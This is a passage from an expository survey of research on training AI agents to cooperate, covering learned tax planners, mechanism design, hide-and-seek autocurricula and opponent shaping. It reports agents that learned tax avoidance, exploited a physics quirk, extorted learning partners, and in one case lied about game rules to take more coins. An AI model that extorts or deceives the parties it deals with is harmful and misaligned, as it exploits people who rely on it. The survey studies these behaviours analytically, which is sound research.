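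*Cooperative Infrastructure*, a teaching guide from the Cooperative AI Foundation, notes that mechanism design assumes somebody can set the rules, and that even where such a body exists, it may not want to promote cooperation. The guide suggests social norms that agents enforce among themselves as one alternative, perhaps with central support such as reliable identification of agents. The designer of a training environment already sets the rules, so the objection mostly concerns deployment. The designer must still decide whose cooperation to encourage, since Tewolde and colleagues warn that agents might also cooperate by colluding against outsiders.

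Contracts also need someone to write them. In *CoopEval*, the models wrote their own, and one good proposal was often enough. Their proposed contracts made cooperation at least weakly dominant (never worse than defecting, and sometimes better) 94% of the time in Public Goods and 81% in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Trust game, where the two players have different roles, most models' contracts did so only 50% to 67% of the time. These games have at most four actions, and the agents can list a payment for each.

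In their larger games, Christoffersen and colleagues wrote the form of the contract by hand and let the agents choose only one number, such as the payment per piece of waste. The researchers had already worked out that waste was what mattered. They acknowledge that the source of the inefficiency will often be harder to see, and suggest that agents should learn which features of a situation to include in a contract.

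*Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) presents a method for learning the payments. A principal, the party that sets the incentives, offers an agent payments for particular actions in a Markov decision process where those actions also affect the principal's reward. The principal first estimates how large the payments must be to change the agent's behaviour, then uses them to steer the agent. If the agent explores enough and learns to respond reasonably well to incentives, average welfare approaches the best possible level over time. The designer no longer needs to know the right payments in advance, but someone must still decide what the principal is allowed to pay for.

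## The view that good rules should be learned in simulated economies

The contracts in the previous section worked well when somebody already knew what to pay for, such as removing waste in Cleanup. This is much harder to know in a larger economy, because a tax changes how much people work, what they sell and at what price, and each change affects everybody else. Supporters of learned rules would build a simulated economy of agents that learn to pursue their own interests, and train a separate system, called a planner, to set the rules and learn which ones turn out well.

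*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) argues that income tax rules should be learned in simulated economies. An economist who wants a provably best tax must simplify the economy until the equations can be solved. The usual models have a single period in which people decide once how much to work, and models with several periods have given concrete results only for two periods. Real data cover only the taxes that governments have tried, and experiments on whole populations are rarely possible or ethical. In a simulation, researchers can test a huge number of tax schedules without having to solve the model on paper.

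### Two older lines of work

One ancestor of this approach is the agent-based economic model, a simulation in which economy-wide patterns arise from many individual agents' decisions. *Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026) traces these models from early work around 1971, in which simple local rules produced collective patterns, to later models of growth, business cycles and the links between households, firms and banks. In the classic models, the modeller writes each agent's behaviour by hand. For example, a household might always spend four-fifths of its income, and it would keep working the same hours under a 90% tax unless the modeller had written a rule for responding to taxes. Zheng and colleagues object that hand-written rules are often rigid and make the results hard to interpret.

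The other precursor is automated mechanism design, in which a computer searches for the rules. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper from the same project, credits Conitzer and Sandholm with formalising the problem in 2002, and Dütting and colleagues with the first use of deep learning to design auctions, in 2019. The bidders in these systems don't learn. Because the search considers only rules that are incentive compatible, or nearly so, the designer can assume honest bids. The designer can't make that assumption when agents move about, gather, build and trade for a thousand steps, because nobody knows beforehand what the best behaviour is. The agents have to learn it while the planner learns the rules, which is called two-level reinforcement learning.

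### The Gather-Trade-Build economy

Gather-Trade-Build, the main test world of the 2021 paper, is a grid of 25 by 25 cells for four agents, with wood and stone appearing in some of the cells. An agent can move, gather resources, offer to buy or sell one unit of a resource for up to 10 coins, build a house, or do nothing. Building a house uses one unit of wood and one of stone, and the builder earns between 10 and 30 coins, depending on a fixed skill that the planner cannot observe. Moving and gathering each take 0.21 units of labour, a trade order takes 0.05 and building takes 2.1.

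A run lasts 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax years. At the start of each year, the planner chooses a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, from 0 to 100% in multiples of 5%. At the end of the year, the simulation collects the tax and shares the revenue equally among the agents.

If an agent has C coins and has done L units of labour so far, its utility is

u = (C^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) − L,

with η set to 0.23, which makes each extra coin worth a little less than the one before. The agent's reward at each step is the change in u. Suppose an agent with 100 coins can earn 10 more by building a house. The coins would raise u by about 3.4, while building costs 2.1 and gathering the materials at least 0.4, so the house is worth building. At a marginal tax rate of 50%, the agent keeps 5 coins and gets back 1.25 as its quarter of the revenue. That raises u by only about 2.2, and the agent does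 better to stay idle.

Zheng and colleagues trained planners on two measures of welfare. One multiplies equality by productivity:

welfare = [1 − (N/(N − 1)) × Gini] × (total coins),

where N is the number of agents and the Gini index is a standard measure of inequality. The term in square brackets is 1 if everyone has the same and 0 if one agent has everything. If four agents have 10, 10, 10 and 70 coins, equality is 0.4 and welfare is 40. A transfer that leaves them with 20, 20, 20 and 40 raises equality to 0.8 and welfare to 80.

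The other measure, which the paper calls utilitarian, is a weighted sum of utilities, Σ ωᵢuᵢ, with each weight ωᵢ proportional to 1/Cᵢ. An agent with 10 coins therefore counts seven times as much as one with 70, so the measure favours the poor more than the name "utilitarian" implies.

### Training two levels at once

The training loop repeats these steps for about a billion steps of simulated time:

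1. Thirty copies of the economy run for 200 steps each under the current policies.
2. Whenever a tax year begins, the planner looks at prices, trades, the agents' possessions and last year's incomes, and sets the rates.
3. The agents see the rates and decide how to act. When the year ends, they pay their tax and receive their share of the revenue.
4. Each agent's reward is the change in its own utility, and the planner's reward is the change in welfare.
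5. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates the agents' policy and the planner's policy, and the loop starts again.

All the agents share one neural network, but they behave differently because each observes its own skill, surroundings and possessions.

This kind of training is unstable because each level changes the problem the other has to solve. Suppose the planner tries a rate of 80% on agents that learned to work when there was no tax. They go on building for a while, the revenue makes everyone more equal, and the planner learns to favor 80%. Then the agents learn to stop working and welfare collapses. The planner cuts the rate, and now the agents' new habits are wrong for the lower tax. The planner needs to know how good a tax is after the agents have adapted to it, but early in training they haven't adapted yet.

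Zheng and colleagues introduced costs in stages. They first trained the agents without taxes while gradually raising the cost of labour. Many actions require labour and few earn anything, so agents that face the full cost from the start may learn to do nothing. They then added taxes, capped at 10%, and raised the cap over the next 27 million steps.

The other remedy was to make the early tax rates close to random. The researchers added a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices, to the planner's training objective. While the bonus was large, the agents met low, high and erratic taxes and learned to adjust to whatever rates they saw. The researchers then reduced the bonus over 50 million steps, so the planner's choices became less random after the agents had learned how to respond.

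### Results against the Saez tax

To check the method, Zheng and colleagues began with an economy simple enough for theory to solve. A hundred agents each choose once how much to work. For this case the economist Emmanuel Saez derived a formula for the best marginal tax rate at income z:

τ(z) = (1 − G(z)) / (1 − G(z) + a(z)e(z)).

G(z) is the weight that society gives to people who earn more than z, and a(z) describes how quickly incomes thin out above z. The elasticity e(z) is the percentage by which income rises when the share that people keep after tax rises by 1%. If people respond strongly to tax, e is large and the best rate is low. The planner was trained without the formula, but it learned a very similar schedule that produced about the same welfare.

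In Gather-Trade-Build, where no formula gives the best tax, the planner did better than the Saez tax. The four-agent Open-Quadrant map has one area with wood and stone, one with only wood, one with only stone and one with neither. On that map, the learned tax raised utilitarian welfare by 8% and the product of equality and productivity by 12%. With ten agents on a larger map, the gains were 2% and 8.6%.

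The Saez formula assumes that one person's response to tax doesn't affect anyone else. In the simulation, only the most skilled builder earned enough to pay the rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins. When that rate rose, the builder bought less wood and stone, prices fell, and the two least skilled agents, who lived by gathering, earned less. The usual way of estimating elasticity, a regression of incomes on tax rates, gave about 0.87, but the formula produced the most welfare when the researchers set elasticity to about 3. With G at 0.5 and a at 2, the formula gives a rate of 22% for an elasticity of 0.87 and 8% for an elasticity of 3.

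The comparison favored the Saez formula in that the researchers searched for the elasticity that suited it best, which no government could do. It also favored the planner, which had practiced for a billion steps in the world where it was tested. The result is good evidence that a formula for independent workers loses welfare once workers trade with each other. It is weaker evidence for the schedule the planner found, which had its highest rates between 39 and 160 coins and its lowest in the brackets just below and just above. Zheng and colleagues say the economies are too complex for an intuitive explanation of such schedules, so a designer who adopted one would have trouble defending it.

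### How the agents avoided tax

The high-earning agents learned to avoid tax without being programmed to. They moved work between tax years so that their income was high in some years and low in others, and they paid less tax than if they had earned the same total evenly.

This works when the tax rate falls as income rises. Suppose, as a simplification, that the rate is 50% on the first 100 coins of a year's income and 10% on anything above that. An agent that earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 50 each year, or 100 in total. If it earns nothing in the first year and 200 in the second, it pays 50 + 10 = 60. With the two rates swapped, the steady earner would pay 20 and the other 60, so there would be no reason to bunch income. Consistent with this, the researchers saw the trick under the learned schedule, whose rates fall at some points as income rises, but not under a version of the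 US federal schedule, whose rates only go up.

The planner's tax gave higher welfare than the alternatives even with the avoidance. An advantage of training the planner and the agents together is that the planner learned to account for avoidance. A designer who wrote the schedule before training the agents would have found the loophole only after the schedule was set.

### Paying learners to cooperate

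In *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) added a planner to two-player social dilemmas. The planner watched each round and gave the players extra rewards or fines to maximise the sum of their original payoffs.

Those original payoffs don't depend on the planner's payments, so ordinary trial and error gives the planner little to go on. A payment matters only because it changes what the players learn. Baumann and colleagues therefore had the planner look one learning step ahead. If θᵢ is the number that sets player i's probability of cooperating, and Δθᵢ is the next change that learning will make to it, then

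welfare after the step ≈ welfare now + Σ Δθᵢ × (rise in welfare per unit of θᵢ).

The payments affect Δθᵢ because each player moves in the direction that raises its own total reward. The planner works out how a small change in the payments would alter each player's next step, and favours changes that push players in a direction that helps the group.

The experiments used the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and Chicken, a game in which defecting is the better move only against a cooperator. Players began with a 25% chance of cooperating and learned over 4,000 rounds. The table gives the probability that both players cooperated at the end.

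| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| Planner active | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Planner then off for 4,000 more rounds | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |
| Planner may only move reward between players | 91.4% | 98.9% | 69.2% |
| Planner estimates values from play | 61.3% | 52.2% | 96.0% |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the planner began by rewarding cooperation. Once cooperation was common, the planner learned that punishing the few defections required smaller payments, and the payments shrank towards zero but were still necessary. When the researchers switched the planner off and let the players keep learning, cooperation survived only in the Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium without payments. A designer who plans to remove an incentive after training should check that the behaviour is an equilibrium without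 it, at least if the agents will keep learning.

The bottom row shows how much the method depends on the planner knowing exactly how the players' policies affect payoffs, as it did in the other experiments. When the planner used estimates from sampled play instead, the average payment in the Prisoner's Dilemma rose from 0.77 to 3.31 and cooperation still fell. Baumann and colleagues propose inferring the players' policies from their actions when the planner can't observe the policies directly, but they leave that for future work.

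### Planners trained on human votes

For both planners, someone had to choose a measure of welfare. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, let people vote on the rules and trained a planner to win their votes.

Their game has four players. One receives 10 coins each round, and the other three each receive the same amount, which is 10 or less. Each player decides how much to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a mechanism divides it among the players. If the mechanism divides it equally, this is a Public Goods game like the one in the previous section, and players get back only 0.4 coins for each coin they put in.

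The researchers recorded thousands of people playing and trained neural networks to imitate how they contributed and voted. They then used reinforcement learning to find the mechanism that won the most votes from these virtual players. After testing it on new people, they used the new data to improve the virtual players and trained the mechanism again. People played ten rounds under each of two mechanisms and voted for one. A mechanism's chance of being used in the final, paid rounds equalled its share of the group's votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference.

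The learned mechanism won 66.2% of votes against equal division, and 60.8% against returning to each player 1.6 times what that player put in. The vote was closest, at 54.5%, against a mechanism that paid players according to the fraction of their own coins they contributed. When the three poorer players had only 2 coins each, there was no reliable difference between these two. The learned mechanism also rewarded contributions relative to what each player had, but it returned almost nothing to players who gave less than about half of their coins. It won 63.3% of votes against human referees, whom the researchers had trained and paid according to the votes they received.

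### Planners in 2025 and 2026

Later work has made the simulated populations larger. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes TaxAI, a simulator with up to 10,000 households and parameters set from US data, in which households again learned to avoid tax. In *TaxAgent* (2025), a language model adjusts the taxes of households that are themselves language models. Researchers have also simulated climate negotiations. In RICE-N, a climate model, regions of the world learn to trade, cut emissions and negotiate, so its designers can compare negotiating rules. A climate club that puts tariffs on outsiders sustained itself in the settings they tried.

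A planner's main difficulty is that it can't observe the agents' traits, such as their skills and preferences. In *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) train a planner to infer these traits from behaviour. One network uses the record of a whole run to assign each agent the traits that best help to predict what happened next. A second network learns to infer the same traits partway through a run, when the planner has to act. The planner trains on imagined runs as well as real ones, which reduces the data it needs. In the four-agent tax world of the AI Economist, it matched the productivity of an ordinary learned planner and achieved more equality. It also did best at placing facilities for residents with different tastes and at arranging agents into teams.

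Under classical mechanism design, the agents would report their traits, and the rules would make honesty their best strategy. Inferring traits from behaviour has no such guarantee. A skilled agent that learns that high output leads to high taxes can work less and pass for an unskilled one, which is the problem that optimal tax theory began with. Zhang and colleagues' theoretical analysis assumes that each agent's way of responding is fixed. The agents in the tax experiment did keep learning, so the good result there is somewhat reassuring. The paper lists scaling to very large systems and interpreting the inferred traits as open problems.

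Other researchers want the planner to intervene less. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, guide a single agent so that a cooperating group settles on the equilibrium the designer prefers.

*Economic World Model*, from November 2026, uses a simulated economy to test decisions before making them. Mi and colleagues trained simulated households to imitate survey data on spending and working hours, and tuned the rest of the economy to national statistics. A language model that could test candidate taxes in the simulation achieved 10.29% higher simulated GDP during a pandemic shock than one that chose without testing, and 8.89% higher without the shock.

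### Do simulations escape the Lucas critique?

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a pattern observed under one policy may not hold under another, because people change their behaviour when the rules change. A government that knows how many hours people work under a 20% tax cannot assume they will work the same hours under a 60% tax. Zheng and colleagues wrote in 2021 that their framework "does not suffer from the Lucas critique", because its agents adapt to each new policy.

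This is correct inside the simulation, where nobody has to assume an elasticity because the agents work out their own response to every schedule. But Lucas's argument applies to anything a model wrongly holds fixed, and the simulation fixes many things, including the utility function, the cost of labour and the way agents learn. If real people differ from the agents in these respects, the planner has adapted to the wrong population.

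Experiments with people suggest that it matters whether the simulated players imitate people or learn to maximise their own return. Koster and colleagues trained a second planner with players of the self-interested kind, like the AI Economist's agents. When endowments were unequal, it gave most of the fund to the three poorer players and little to the rich one. With real people, the rich player soon stopped contributing and everyone was worse off. Overall, 57.2% of participants preferred the mechanism trained on imitations of people. With equal endowments the two did about equally well, so assuming self-interest was adequate in that simpler case. Zheng and colleagues had also tested their 2020 tax on people recruited online. It had beaten the Saez tax by 16% in simulation on the trade-off between equality and productivity, but with people the two were about level on that measure, although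 the learned tax did better on welfare weighted towards the poor.

Imitating people doesn't settle the matter either, because a model trained on behaviour under old rules may be wrong about behaviour under new ones, which was Lucas's original objection. Koster and colleagues dealt with this by testing each new mechanism on people and retraining. According to a 2025 survey cited by Rawat, such models are not robust to people who expect to be modelled and act strategically. To meet Lucas's objection, Mi and colleagues trained their simulated households to predict changes in behaviour as well as levels. The simulated distribution of spending overlapped with the real one by 94.9%, but individual changes in working hours, which a tax planner most needs to know, were harder to predict.

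The critique is weaker when the planner's task is to govern AI agents in the same world where they train, because the simulated agents are then the real ones and their adaptation is what the designer wants to measure. It applies again if the rules are meant for other agents or for people.

### Which welfare, and which actions

Even with a perfect model of its agents, a planner's choices depend on its objective. In the example of four agents with 10, 10, 10 and 70 coins, a planner that maximises equality multiplied by productivity would give up almost half of all the coins to reach the more equal split. A planner that maximises what the Cooperative AI Foundation guide calls egalitarian welfare, the welfare of the worst-off individual, would do the same, but one that maximises only total coins would not give up any.

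The choice also changes which existing policy looks best. In Gather-Trade-Build, the Saez tax always beat the US federal schedule on utilitarian welfare, but the federal schedule often won on equality times productivity. Zheng and colleagues count it as a strength that their planner came out ahead on both measures. Since they trained a separate planner for each, the result shows that the method can optimise for whatever goal it is given, but not which goal is right. Rawat reports a much larger gain in TaxAI, where a later planner produced four times the GDP per person that the Saez tax did. Saez's formula was never meant to maximise GDP, so that figure is weak evidence about which tax is better.

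If participants vote on the rules, researchers don't have to choose how to measure a good rule, but a majority can exploit a minority, as Koster and colleagues acknowledge. The rich player in their game was protected because everyone else lost out if that player stopped contributing, but a minority with nothing to withhold would not have this protection.

The list of actions available to the agents matters just as much. Agents in Gather-Trade-Build shifted income between years, but they could not hide income or move to another country, so the planner's tax was never tested against either response. Rawat calls the result "suggestive rather than decisive" because it depends both on the measure of welfare and on the absence of responses outside the modelled actions. Designers can add actions and train again, which may well produce a different tax, but they can only add actions that someone has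 thought of.

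## The view that the choice of co-players matters most

Even when repetition makes cooperation possible in the Prisoner's Dilemma, universal defection remains an equilibrium. Supporters of the third view argue that what agents learn in such a game depends mainly on which co-players they train with, so the population of co-players is the designer's strongest tool.

The Prisoner's Dilemma matrix from the earlier sections shows why. Defecting always gains 1 immediately. The partner's cooperation is worth 2, so cooperating is better only if it raises the partner's chance of cooperating in the next round by more than 50 percentage points. Under the same rules and rewards, the agent learns to defect if its partner always cooperates or always defects, because its choices don't affect the partner's. If the partner plays tit-for-tat, the agent does best to cooperate in every round but the last.

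A designer can choose co-players even when the rules must stay fixed, perhaps because the environment imitates a real market. But this method can only select among the outcomes the rules make possible. In a one-round game where defection is dominant, no choice of co-players will teach a selfish agent to cooperate.

### Autocurricula and the hide-and-seek experiment

When co-players are also learning, each one's progress sets a new problem for the others. The resulting sequence of problems, which no designer wrote, is called an autocurriculum. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, produced one by training two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world. The world had walls, as well as boxes and ramps that agents could move or lock in place. The seekers had to stand still for the first 40% of each game. At each step,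 the hiders received a reward of 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite reward, and neither team was rewarded for touching objects.

| Games played so far | New behaviour |
|---|---|
| Start | Hiders run away and seekers chase them |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters out of boxes and lock them |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to get over the walls |
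| About 110 million | Hiders move the ramps far away and lock them |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

The researchers had expected the fourth stage to be the last. Riding a box worked because an agent could push itself along even when standing on a box it was gripping. Like the tax avoiders in the previous section, the seekers could use only the actions the designers allowed, but they combined them in a way the designers had not foreseen.

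Agents trained on small batches of experience never reached the fourth stage, and agents trained in a less varied world went through fewer stages. The skills also transferred only moderately to other tasks. On several tests of abilities such as navigation and construction, agents that had played hide-and-seek learned somewhat faster or ended up somewhat better than agents starting from scratch.

Agents that start from pretrained models need much less practice. In *AgentGarten* (2026), they played hide-and-seek using only rendered images of the world, and after each round wrote advice for the next round's agents. They built shelters and used ramps within a handful of games. They had already learned what ramps are for in pretraining, so they did not need millions of games against improving opponents to learn it.

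An autocurriculum has no built-in tendency towards cooperation. The hiders helped each other because they shared a reward, and whatever they gained the seekers lost. Even when all the players share a reward, an agent that practises only with copies of itself may learn habits that confuse other partners. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes one remedy, Fictitious Co-Play, which trains an agent to work with a population that includes agents at different stages of learning, so that it meets beginners as well as experts. Only a test with co-players held out of training can show whether this has worked.

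### Training against a world that never responds

Much of AI training includes no co-players that respond to the agent. Language models learn from a fixed body of text and then from a frozen reward model, and developers measure their progress on fixed benchmarks. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that even an extremely capable system built this way is unlikely to cooperate. They call the approach solipsistic because it assumes that the world does not respond to what the agent does, that deployment will resemble training, and that other agents are patterns to predict. An environment with several participants can have the same fault, as in Prime Intellect's default set-up, where the simulated user never learns.

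Trivedi and colleagues open with an imagined Friday evening in 2027. Competing reservation systems have learned to make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and prices rise with the apparent demand. Tables stand empty in fully booked restaurants while hundreds of people cannot get a seat, although every system has done its job well. They define cooperation as the process by which a society of adapting people and machines settles on good equilibria and avoids bad ones like this.

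They define the train-test-deploy gap of a policy π as

Gap(π) = J_train(π) − J_deploy(π).

J_train is the expected total reward if everyone else keeps behaving as in the historical data, and J_deploy is the expected total reward once the others have responded to π.

The Prisoner's Dilemma gives a simple example. If every partner in the data cooperated, an agent that defects in a share d of the rounds expects an average payoff of 2 + d per round, so training pushes d up to 1. After deployment, the agent's partners start to copy its moves, so they cooperate in only a share 1 − d of the rounds and the agent gets 2(1 − d) + d = 2 − d. This is 2d less than it expected, so an agent that always defects gets 1 instead of 3.

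Trivedi and colleagues call a policy self-undermining when changes that raise its training score lower its score in deployment. This happens only if the agent's partners respond strongly enough. If they copied only a share k of the defections, the agent would get 2 + (1 − 2k)d in deployment, and defecting would still raise its score whenever k was below 1/2. The argument therefore offers little reassurance to anyone who cannot retaliate.

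One objection is that a capable enough system could predict how others will react. That would work in this example, because an agent that knew k could choose the best d without ever having met a partner who responds. Trivedi and colleagues answer that real reactions are much harder to predict. Nobody has data on how people behave towards a system that has never existed, people may react to the prediction itself, and the number of possible combinations of reactions is enormous. They point to financial markets, where decades of better models have not made long-range prediction reliable, because traders act on any pattern they find and so remove it.

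These are good reasons to expect mistakes, but they do not show that prediction must fail. Some predictions remain true after everyone has reacted to them, such as the prediction that other drivers will keep to the left. It is harder to predict which of several equilibria will occur, since that depends on what the others expect. The market example also concerns traders of roughly similar ability, so it is weaker evidence about one system that is far more capable than everyone around it. Trivedi and colleagues add that even a perfect predictor would lack legitimacy if people could not challenge its decisions. That is a reason for a society not to accept such a system, but it isn't evidence of how the system would behave.

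A more serious weakness of the reply is that an agent can predict reactions correctly and still not cooperate. Researchers have built agents that anticipate how other agents will learn, and many of these use that ability to exploit the others.

### Opponent shaping

Baumann and colleagues' planner looked one learning step ahead to see how its payments would change the players. In opponent shaping, a player does something similar for its own benefit, choosing its behaviour partly for its effect on what a co-player will learn. The first well-known method was LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which Jakob Foerster and others introduced in 2018. An ordinary learner changes its policy in whatever way would raise its reward if its co-player stayed the same. A LOLA agent also considers how that change would affect the co-player's next update. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026),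 ordinary learners in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma kept defecting, but LOLA agents surprised the researchers by rediscovering tit-for-tat.

LOLA requires knowledge of how its opponent learns, and it accounts only for its immediate effect on the opponent's updates. M-FOS (Model-Free Opponent Shaping), from 2022, avoids both limits by treating a series of games as one long task, with the opponent learning between games.

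Extortion is often the most profitable way to shape an ordinary learner. Suppose an extorter never cooperates after its partner has defected, but cooperates three times out of four after its partner has cooperated. Each time the partner cooperates, it loses 1 in that round and gains an average of 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 in the next, so it learns to cooperate all the time. It then averages 1.5 per round, while the extorter averages 2 + 0.25 = 2.25. The split is unfair to the partner, but it would get only about 1 per round by defecting.

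Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, showed that a small language model can learn to shape another's learning for its own gain, whether or not the other benefits. The opponent learned after every 20-round game, while the shaper learned only after a series of five games, so the shaper could discover how its play affected the opponent's learning. Two ordinary learners ended in mutual defection and got 1 point each per round, whereas a shaper got 3.96 and its opponent got 0.10. When the researchers changed the shaper's payoffs so that it gained most from mutual cooperation, the same method taught the opponent to cooperate, and the opponent's payoff rose to 2.86.

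### The mixed pool of Weis and colleagues

Extortion becomes less profitable when the victim can extort too. Earlier research had found that shapers could end up cooperating if they met both ordinary learners and other shapers, but the researchers had to build the two kinds of agent separately. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) got cooperation from standard reinforcement learning by changing the mixture of co-players.

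Their agents played a Prisoner's Dilemma of 100 rounds, with each payoff 1 lower than in the matrix above. A learning agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a random fixed strategy. Each fixed strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, all drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The learning agent had to infer from the moves which kind of opponent it faced, using a small recurrent network that could remember the whole game.

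The researchers tried two training methods. One was A2C, a standard algorithm that reinforces actions which turn out better than expected. The other, their own Predictive Policy Improvement, trains a network to predict the next move, observation and reward. The agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds after each possible action a, which gives an estimated value Q(a), and then chooses with probability

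π(a) ∝ p(a) × exp(βQ(a)),

where p(a) is the network's own prediction of what the agent will do and β sets how far high-value actions gain at the expense of others. The network then trains on the new games, and the cycle repeats. With either method, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other.

This is surprising because most of the fixed strategies reward defection. Suppose for simplicity that a fixed strategy depends only on the agent's last move. The agent does better by cooperating only if the strategy's chance of cooperating is more than 50 percentage points higher after the agent cooperates than after it defects. With two probabilities drawn at random, that happens one time in eight, so the agents cannot just have kept a habit of cooperating that they learned from the fixed strategies.

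Weis and colleagues explained the result by training agents on one part of the process at a time.

1. **Diversity teaches adaptation within an episode.** They trained an agent only against the fixed strategies. No single way of playing is best against all of them, so the agent learned to identify its opponent during the game and switch to the best response. Its network weights stay the same while it does this, and only its memory of the game changes. This is in-context learning.
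2. **Adaptation can be exploited.** They froze that agent and trained a newcomer against it. The newcomer learned to extort it, earning about 1.9 per round with Predictive Policy Improvement and 2.25 with A2C, on the scale of the earlier matrix.
3. **Mutual exploitation pushes both sides towards cooperation.** They then trained two of these extorters against each other. Within a game, each one's pressure made the other cooperate more, and training reinforced the change.

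In the mixed pool, all this happens at once. The fixed strategies keep the learning agents adaptable, which lets them put pressure on each other.

The third step works only if both agents can adapt. Two copies of the simple extorter described earlier would end up defecting forever, because each would answer defection with defection and neither would return to cooperation first. Agents that adapt can escape this, since the best response to an extorter is to cooperate more.

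Two ablations, experiments that remove one ingredient to test its effect, support this account. In the first, the researchers told each agent at the start of the game whom it was facing, by giving it a fixed opponent's five probabilities or a marker if the opponent was a learning agent. With this information, the agents ended up defecting against each other. An agent that knows its opponent does not need to learn to adapt during the game, so other agents cannot influence it through that adaptation.

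In the second ablation, the agents trained only against other learning agents and again ended in mutual defection. For Predictive Policy Improvement, the researchers also had to change the pretraining data, which had come from games between fixed strategies, so the ablation changed two things at once. The A2C agents had no such pretraining, so their defection is clearer evidence that the fixed strategies mattered.

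### Cooperation that rests on threats

Partway through training, the agents in the mixed pool were opening games by trying to extort their co-players, and they mostly defected once they recognised a fixed strategy that did not retaliate as tit-for-tat does. A partner who always cooperated would probably fare badly against them. A designer who wants agents to treat defenceless people well needs something besides a mixed pool.

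The threats also depend on a long relationship. Trivedi and colleagues point out that deployed AI systems often interact anonymously or through intermediaries, and that someone can retrain them or give them a new identity. An agent then has less reason to fear retaliation. Even in the experiment, every game ended after exactly 100 rounds, which in theory should make selfish players defect throughout. Weis and colleagues say that 100 rounds is practically endless for networks as small as theirs, but a more capable agent might keep track of the rounds and defect.

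The evidence so far comes from one game with two players and two actions, and from networks with only 128 units in their memory. The third step was also less reliable with A2C, where pairs of extorters at first moved towards cooperation but some later fell back into defection.

### Language models and richer games

Weis and colleagues suggest that their method should scale to large models, which already learn in context and have trained on very varied data. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have repeated the experiment directly with language models. In the nearest test, *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models from several families by ordinary reinforcement learning, each against itself. The models ended up playing greedily in all three games. This matches the second ablation, and suggests that varied pretraining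 data cannot replace varied co-players during training.

Not every pool of co-players leads to cooperation. Piche and colleagues also let their agents play against stored earlier versions of themselves, but the agents still earned only 1.0 per round in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoff for mutual defection. Earlier versions of a greedy agent are probably too similar for it to learn anything new from them. The agents cooperated, and their average payoff rose to 2.96, when the researchers added Advantage Alignment, a form of opponent shaping. It encourages actions that help the partner if the agent has recently done better than expected, and discourages them if it has done worse. With this addition, the stored versions helped in a game about dividing items, where removing them cut the average payoff from 111 to 83. The method is still unreliable, since two of eight training runs ended in greedy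 play.

Proponents' best evidence that co-players matter comes from training a new agent against different frozen partners in a game about dividing coins. Each player draws a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and each coin is worth ten times as much to the player with the winning hand. The players exchange messages and then propose how to divide the coins. Against the language model GPT-OSS-120B, the new agent learned to take more than its share, sometimes by lying about which hand wins. Against a partner trained with Advantage Alignment, it learned to cooperate. The game and the learning method were the same, so the difference came from the partner.

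Adapting within an episode does not always help language models cooperate. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B, answering without reasoning first, cooperated in 99% of Prisoner's Dilemma rounds when it could see one earlier round, but in only 25% when it could see 80. Several other models, including GPT-OSS-120B, stayed near 100% however many rounds they could see. However, a partner that always cooperates is easy to exploit, as Piche and colleagues' agent showed.

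Lee, Wang and colleagues used a mixed population to train the rule by which an agent learns in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026). At first, copies of the agent made up 40% of its opponents and ordinary learners another 40%, and the rest almost always cooperated or almost always defected. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the finished agent got ordinary learners to cooperate in 93% of rounds by the end while cooperating in only 16% itself. It came to cooperate almost completely with copies of itself. Two rival methods trained agents only against ordinary learners, and these agents scored lowest of all the methods tested when they played copies of themselves in Chicken.

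Lee and colleagues had less success in the Coin Game, a grid-world version of the dilemma in which players collect coins. There the learned rule behaved like ordinary reinforcement learning and did not shape its opponent, probably because the researchers had allowed it only to rescale an ordinary update. The reward also contributed to the agent's cooperation with its copies in the matrix games. Whenever two copies trained together, Lee and colleagues gave each the average of both payoffs, so neither could gain at the other's expense.

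## The view that agents should share one reward, or trade for it

Lee and colleagues shared payoffs only between copies of their agent. Supporters of the fourth view make sharing the main method. An owner who trains all the agents does not have to give them competing interests. The owner can reward every agent for the joint result instead of looking for rules or co-players that make rivals cooperate.

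Suppose each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma from the earlier sections receives the average of the two payoffs. Each gets 2 if both cooperate, 1.5 if only one defects and 1 if both defect. Cooperating is now dominant, because it always raises a player's own reward by 0.5. The agents no longer have a conflict of interest, but they may still fail to coordinate, as ordinary learners sometimes did in Devlin and Kudenko's game.

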